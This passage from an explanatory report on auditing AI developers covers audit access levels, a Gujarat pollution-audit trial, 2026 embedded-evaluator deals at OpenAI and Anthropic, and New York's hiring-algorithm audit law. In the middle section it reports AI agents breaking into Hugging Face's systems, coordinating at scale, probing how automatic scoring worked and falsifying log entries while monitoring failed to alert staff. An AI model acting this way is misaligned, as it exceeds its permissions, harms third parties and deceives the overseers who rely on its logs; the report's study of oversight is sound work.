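| AAL-4 | The conclusion would hold even if the company tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

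An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding applies to the system tested, under those conditions, and doesn't show that the company is safe, because developers run many models at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. Even the audited product may change within days if the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.

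At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor can look into any system or decision and watches major training runs as they happen. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for situations with very high stakes, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

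"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced models, and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready for use. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of that year, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest.

By autumn 2026 developers were promising access closer to the higher levels. Anthropic said evaluators working inside the company would have access comparable to an employee's (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

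Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, which is long enough for an AAL-2 audit. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Readers of the eventual report will need to know what OpenAI withheld, who chose the auditor and who controlled its work.

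### Theft, privacy and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Smaller disclosures can also harm the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out a model's size and some of its design from output probabilities alone, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

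Auditors can study a model's weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers keep the weights on their own servers and let auditors run white-box tests through a controlled interface, or invite them to work in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Contracts can forbid auditors to reveal what they see, as they do in finance. Employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and fully secure, and an outsider could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of the model's internal values.

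Giving auditors access also raises privacy problems, because training data and usage records can contain personal information, and the law restricts who may see some datasets. Developers can remove names, supervise auditors while they read sensitive files, or use cryptographic tools that run a test without showing the auditor the data. Limiting auditors to queries doesn't remove the risk, because researchers have extracted training data through ordinary queries.

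Audits also take staff time and can delay a release. If the developer keeps improving the model during the audit, the version it releases may differ from the one the auditor tested. The fees are less of an obstacle for the largest companies. At $600,000 each, AAL-1 audits of all 13 companies in the 2025 Index would cost $7.8 million, less than IBM reported spending to build one Granite model.

The experiment by Goyal and colleagues answers these objections for some claims. A developer that refuses to share activations can still allow a good fairness audit if it permits enough queries. For an audit to detect familiar kinds of lie, the developer might share a single layer and keep the rest of the model private. But if the auditor suspects the developer of falsifying answers, a developer that gives only yes-or-no answers can't make up for this by allowing more queries. Queries also can't reveal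 whether managers overruled their safety staff before a release, so the auditor needs records and interviews for that.

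## Who should choose, pay and edit the auditor?

An auditor who sees everything may still hold back if its next contract or invitation depends on the company it is checking. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial there that changed the terms on which auditors worked.

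### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has made Gujarat's more polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. For most plants, that was less than the measurements would cost. Auditors and plants said some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

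The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate work. But the state's pollution control board thought the reports were so unreliable that it hardly used them.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the trial. A randomly chosen half moved to a new system with four changes:

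- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a recheck.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

In plants that still hired their own auditors, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 28 per cent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from J-PAL, the economists' own research centre. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the board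 had credible figures.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new system. Their terms of work therefore affected their reporting more than their personal honesty did.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped in the second year. In 2015, Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits whom. Another government that copied only random assignment would be relying on a change that nobody has tested alone.

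### Six days at OpenAI

AI companies choose their own evaluators, much as the factories did. The most detailed record of the terms comes from the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July and eight days later agreed to let in three researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

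The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question, and the answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

OpenAI also limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out earlier misconduct during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Both sides agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The researchers also would not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the incident one of 80 that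 showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The researchers had planned to spend two days on site. They started with about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned how OpenAI had put this set together and pointed out gaps in it, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. They did not receive a further 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set, until the third visit. They could then trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board, but because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they held slightly more than 90 per cent of that activity. If they had left after two days, they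 would have reported on a sample that the company had selected.

They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but could not query the main model involved, which the company had deactivated. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they used agents to search and summarise them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was one of the two involved in the incident, and made errors that the three sometimes took a while to catch.

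METR took no fee, as is its policy, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's model for the analysis.

### What the public learned

OpenAI had already described the agents' coordination at a security conference on 5 August. The outside report added the scale of the incident, with about 1,200 agents in contact and 700 involved in the attack. It also corrected press stories that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators also found falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, so future auditors can't assume that an agent's logs are accurate.

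The most embarrassing facts about OpenAI came from the company's own report, published the same day. According to Forlini, OpenAI disclosed in it that the company had not known about the breach for a week and that its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. METR and Redwood had not seen this report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. They could therefore vouch for much of the account of the agents' actions, but not for OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

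### Who held the pen

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from an outline of its scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

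According to a redaction statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the cases noted in the text. METR had put a similar statement on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a statement helps because a company can't quietly cut the main finding unless the evaluator is willing to sign something false. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's view of what is important.

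The investigators admitted in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a future incident. They said this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues had described the same pressure in January, when they wrote that an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid upsetting its developer. Readers of the August report can't tell which sentences this pressure changed.

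The investigators praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Mother Jones was less impressed, and pointed to the short visits and the heavy use of AI in the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, had himself written that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

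Two months earlier, METR had worked under tighter control when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. By contrast, a company that can only redact has to leave the evaluator's conclusions in place, unless it can argue that they are confidential.

### The dispute over publication

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made them the first step in a plan to slow AI development. He wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day, and OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence" within days.

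Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic were among the backers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Independent evaluation was one of the accord's four safety measures, but the accord had no details on how evaluation should work. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

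In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations. The companies feared that outsiders would take trade secrets to rivals. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

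Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

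Under both replies, the companies could keep some of the control they had promised to give up. Facts about how a developer trains a model can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger, and the company decides which passages to cut. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

### Anthropic's terms

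Anthropic published firmer terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic could require cuts within narrow categories, and METR could publicly object to a cut without revealing what had been removed.

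Other evaluators got less access and freedom. Anthropic was developing three tiers for evaluators, and those in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This may be sensible caution with a new partner, but it also means an evaluator has to satisfy the company it is judging before it can publish freely.

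Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before it settled these terms. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company conceded that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't decline the examiners its regulator sends, whereas Anthropic picked METR and wrote the tiers.

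### OpenAI's terms

The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November were METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's six-person team will write two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

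The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning before a training run. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo has no document to support it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but not what the engineer said.

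OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview freely. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to interview more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

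Among the other assessors, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal workings, will help OpenAI debug its training runs. Goodfire will also publish what it finds, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

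| Arrangement in 2026 | The company's power over the published text |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR and Redwood's investigation, August | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an outline of scope and terms |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, October | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's upper two tiers, October | Anthropic can redact; the evaluator can object in public |
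| Apollo at OpenAI, November | OpenAI can seek redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; remarks by staff need confirmation or other proof |

Evaluators therefore gained some freedom over the year, at least formally. Because no government granted that freedom, a company could withdraw it when an agreement ends.

### Capture and audit washing

An auditor is captured when it starts to favour the companies it is meant to check, usually because it needs their money, access or goodwill. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own trial offers some hope, because the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed.

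A captured auditor makes audit washing easy, but a company can also do it with an honest audit, for example by citing a narrow one as though it covered the whole company. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, it described the Hugging Face investigation as part of its years of work with outside evaluators. That was true, but a reader who knew only this might assume METR and Redwood had judged OpenAI's safeguards, which they had agreed not to do.

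METR's record suggests that evaluators chosen by a company don't always give in to it. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used AI, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR its deepest level of access five months later.

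METR criticised Anthropic again on 5 November. After about 11 weeks with internal data and interviews with employees, it estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Only an outsider with inside access could have produced this kind of finding, and it appeared in the month Anthropic planned to go public.

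But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, so the public could learn that the company's report was misleading but not exactly how misleading. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too.

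### Better terms

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for nearly every part of the arrangement. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have long experience of auditing and an interest in its growth.

Auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random, so a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor to get a better report. But random assignment needs somebody with the authority to impose it and a list of auditors who are all good enough. Where these are missing, Brundage and colleagues favour standard contracts that set the same minimum access and reporting duties for every audit. A developer could still pick a friendly auditor, but not one that accepted weaker terms.

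Payment is in some ways an easier problem for AI audits than for factory audits. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its updates page. The $400,000 of free model use was worth less than 1 per cent of that. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. By that measure METR does not depend on OpenAI. But donations cannot buy METR access to OpenAI's transcripts, so a rule about fees would not address the pressure that its researchers described in their footnote.

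A regulator could pay commercial auditors from a pool, as in Gujarat, or the industry could fund them through a levy. Insurers could also pay. They have reason to want accurate reports because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they may have little interest in harms that their policies don't cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these models yet because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

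A rule could let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. Under such a rule, METR and Redwood could have asked in August why nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack. The developer would still see a draft and could correct factual errors, but its comments would be on record so that readers could see its objections.

An arbitrator would settle disputes over cuts to the report. This would change more than the right to complain in public, because that right leaves the final decision with the company. In November, for instance, an arbitrator could have seen METR's full estimates and decided whether a rounded figure would have helped Anthropic's competitors. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the uncut report.

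Conflicts of interest are common because many AI specialists own shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues would forbid the person who leads an audit from owning such shares and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They would also make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and separate auditing from consulting. This last rule could affect Accenture, which sells consulting on a large scale, and Goodfire, which will be helping to improve the training runs it studies.

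Some measures against leaks would make conflicts of interest worse. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An employee is unlikely to speak frankly in front of the observer, and an evaluator who can work for only one developer at a time depends on it more. Anthropic's approach, which has smaller drawbacks, is to keep METR's embedded team separate from METR's other researchers, who can't see the team's work.

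Accreditation could give buyers and governments a list of competent auditors, with special certificates for subjects such as biological weapons. But Gujarat certified its auditors, rotated them and could disqualify them, and they still invented readings. An accrediting body therefore has to inspect auditors' work as well as their qualifications. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, repeat some audits and withdraw the licences of auditors who did poor work.

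Rechecks catch cheats most easily when each auditor does a lot of work. If an auditor in Gujarat faked ten readings and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of a recheck, the chance that the agency would test at least one of them was

1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

An auditor of foundation models might complete only three audits a year. At the same recheck rate of one in five, the chance of at least one being rechecked is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A regulator should therefore repeat most or all of these audits. A second basic audit of every company in the latest Index would cost at most another $7.8 million. The developer would also have to preserve the model and its records, since a second team can't repeat tests on a system that no longer runs.

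### The case for letting companies choose

Very few people can do this work so far. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20, and that the specialised organisations and government institutes together had a few hundred people working on the most advanced models. If a regulator had picked a firm for the Hugging Face investigation at random from all those that offer some kind of AI audit, it could easily have picked one that had never read an agent's transcript.

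Companies can also move quickly when they are willing. OpenAI had investigators on its premises eight days after it admitted responsibility, while its own inquiry was still under way. It gave them more data when they asked, and they said this greatly strengthened the report. A developer forced to accept an auditor it didn't choose might hand over only what the contract required.

Voluntary arrangements also let both sides learn what an evaluator needs. METR has long been open about the limits of these arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with commitments on access. Those commitments would be harder to write well if nobody had tried the work first.

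These are good reasons to let companies choose their auditors for now, but they don't justify letting companies edit or approve a report, select the employees an evaluator may talk to or decide which dates count. The shortage of experts could also last longer if companies keep inviting the same few organisations and newcomers start with the least access. Even before there are enough auditors for random assignment, a government could let each developer choose its first auditor from an approved list, and the government could then appoint a second auditor to recheck the work.

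## What have legally required audits of algorithms produced?

Most AI developers can decide whether to give auditors access, but two laws require companies to have algorithms audited and to publish the results. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Neither law is about foundation models, but both combine disclosure with independent auditors, as recommended in the 2023 claim. The New York law is also meant to involve an affected community, job applicants, who are supposed to read the results and act on them.

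### How the New York law works

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The employer hires the auditor, who must not have a financial stake in the employer or the tool.

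The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves to the next stage, and

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. If the tool had selected 30 women, their rate would be 0.375 and the ratio would be 0.75.

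Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. The audit has to cover sex, race and combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability.

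When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues object that employers don't use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

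### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, looking for audit reports and notices to applicants. They searched as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

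The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have published an audit, so the share that had published one, about 5 per cent, is probably higher than it would be in a fairer sample.

Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law, because the duty to audit applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same software and get the same scores. If one says the score is its most important factor and the other says its recruiters give more weight to interviews, only the first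 needs an audit. Each employer makes this judgement itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

An employer that hasn't published an audit may therefore have no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or unaware of the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether the employer is obeying the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

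This wording was disputed before the law took effect. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but companies asked to keep it, and the city did. People who knew how the rules were drafted told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition. Labour unions hardly took part in the consultation, and few comments discussed how the details would affect job applicants.

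Wright and colleagues propose requiring an audit of any tool that turns information about applicants into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

### Why employers keep audits to themselves

Auditors told Groves and her co-authors that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Employers have a financial reason not to publish. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, but publishing a low impact ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The law offers no safe harbor to employers that publish unfavourable results.

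Wright and colleagues give one example that fits this explanation. An employer removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked why. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

The legal risk has since moved from federal to state law. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that allege unequal effects without proof of intent. In December 2025, however, New York State wrote such claims expressly into its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A published ratio could therefore still help a plaintiff.

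### What auditors had to work with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew them well. The interviewees' main complaint was about access to data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the software vendor often holds the records and has no obligation to share them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Others said that confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors had prevented them from getting data.

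Some clients had no data on applicants' race or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client made up the missing figures by assuming that half its applicants were women, as in the general population. Auditors also guessed people's race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid this.

The rules gave auditors a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One said that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick the rows of data that gave excellent results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law even allows an employer to leave out data from particular periods, as long as it discloses the choice.

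The interviewees disagreed about what counted as an independent auditor. Some also advised clients on how to reduce bias, while others thought this would compromise their independence and refused to call themselves auditors. Some employers had early audits done by another of their own departments, which they considered independent enough.

In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra queries improved estimates of a fairness gap more than access to a model's internal workings did. The New York auditors' experience is consistent with this. They could have calculated an impact ratio without seeing the software's code, but they would have needed to know who had applied and what had happened to those applicants.

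### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because some reports covered several tools or jobs. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of these companies used software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software.

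Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits, whereas Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. These results do not necessarily conflict, because an audit contains many ratios, and the nine low ones could have been spread across most of the earlier study's 13 different reports. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, especially where a group had few applicants.

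Missing information was a more serious problem:

| Gap in the published audits | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| No job or position named | 62% |
| At least one ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out | 54% |

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the unknown applicants could change a ratio. If a group had *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

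s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

In the earlier example, the tool selected 36 of 80 women and the impact ratio was 0.90. Now suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36 / 120 = 0.30 and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected all 40, the rate would be 76 / 120 = 0.63 and the ratio would rise to 1.27. An employer that calculated a ratio of 0.90 can't rule out either result.

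By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the method assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how often the tool selected people who had not stated their group, but the law doesn't require this.

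The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Small samples give unreliable ratios, but the exemption mostly removed Indigenous applicants from the published results. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios under this exemption.

Some audits did not describe the employer's hiring at all. Employers may pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Auditors may also use test data if there are too few real records, as they did in 16 per cent of the reports. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. A fair generator produces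 similar scores for every group, so this test could not have revealed bias in the tool.

Employers and vendors could still present such results as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green. Presenting results this way is close to audit washing, even if everyone involved followed the rules.

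### A complaint system without complaints

The law relies on applicants to report violations, so they have to know an employer used a tool, find the audit and understand it. The Cornell students, who had been trained for the task, often failed to find a report or notice after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. None of the reports the researchers collected explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who objects to the software can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one. No law makes employers publish how biased their human recruiters are.

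In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's information line with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The line's staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carried out about a fifth of the audits reported in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

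The department received very few complaints and did not try to find out why. It examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some that concerned auditors' independence and methods. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or ask the city's technology office for help.

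The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, because the city keeps no register of audits. As a result, the department checked only employers that had published something. An employer that had ignored the law completely was less likely to be inspected than one that had tried to comply.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better training and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

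Enforcement may still become stricter. The department has taken a more aggressive approach to consumer protection and automated decisions under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and with a larger budget and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Did the first round teach anybody anything?

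One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to the first pancake, which turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Others said it had persuaded clients to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time. Wright and colleagues think the law's best effect may be to make employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That may not have made its hiring fairer, since human recruiters can be biased too.

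There is little sign that the second round of audits was larger or better than the first, as it should have been if the first had built skills and habits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from the second half of 2023 but 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of them. Their collection of 44 reports includes at most 19 from the first ten months of 2024. Some employers may have stopped using their tools or published after the search ended, so the number that missed a required audit is unknown. Almost all the repeat audits used the same auditor and the same type of data, and some seemed to use data from the same period, which would reveal little about the tool's latest year.

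The law has done better at producing evidence that others can use, though outside experts deserve much of the credit. Employers often replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the first year's results would have been lost if researchers had not saved copies. Those researchers also built the public dataset that the law had not provided. The state's Comptroller used the companies they had identified to show how poor the city's checks were. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool and to keep earlier reports online.

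The evidence on later audit rounds predates the department's promised reforms, so better enforcement could still improve the audits. But it would not change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves, or give the city a minimum ratio to enforce. Illinois has avoided the second problem by forbidding employers, since January 2026, to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

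### Yearly audits of online platforms in Europe

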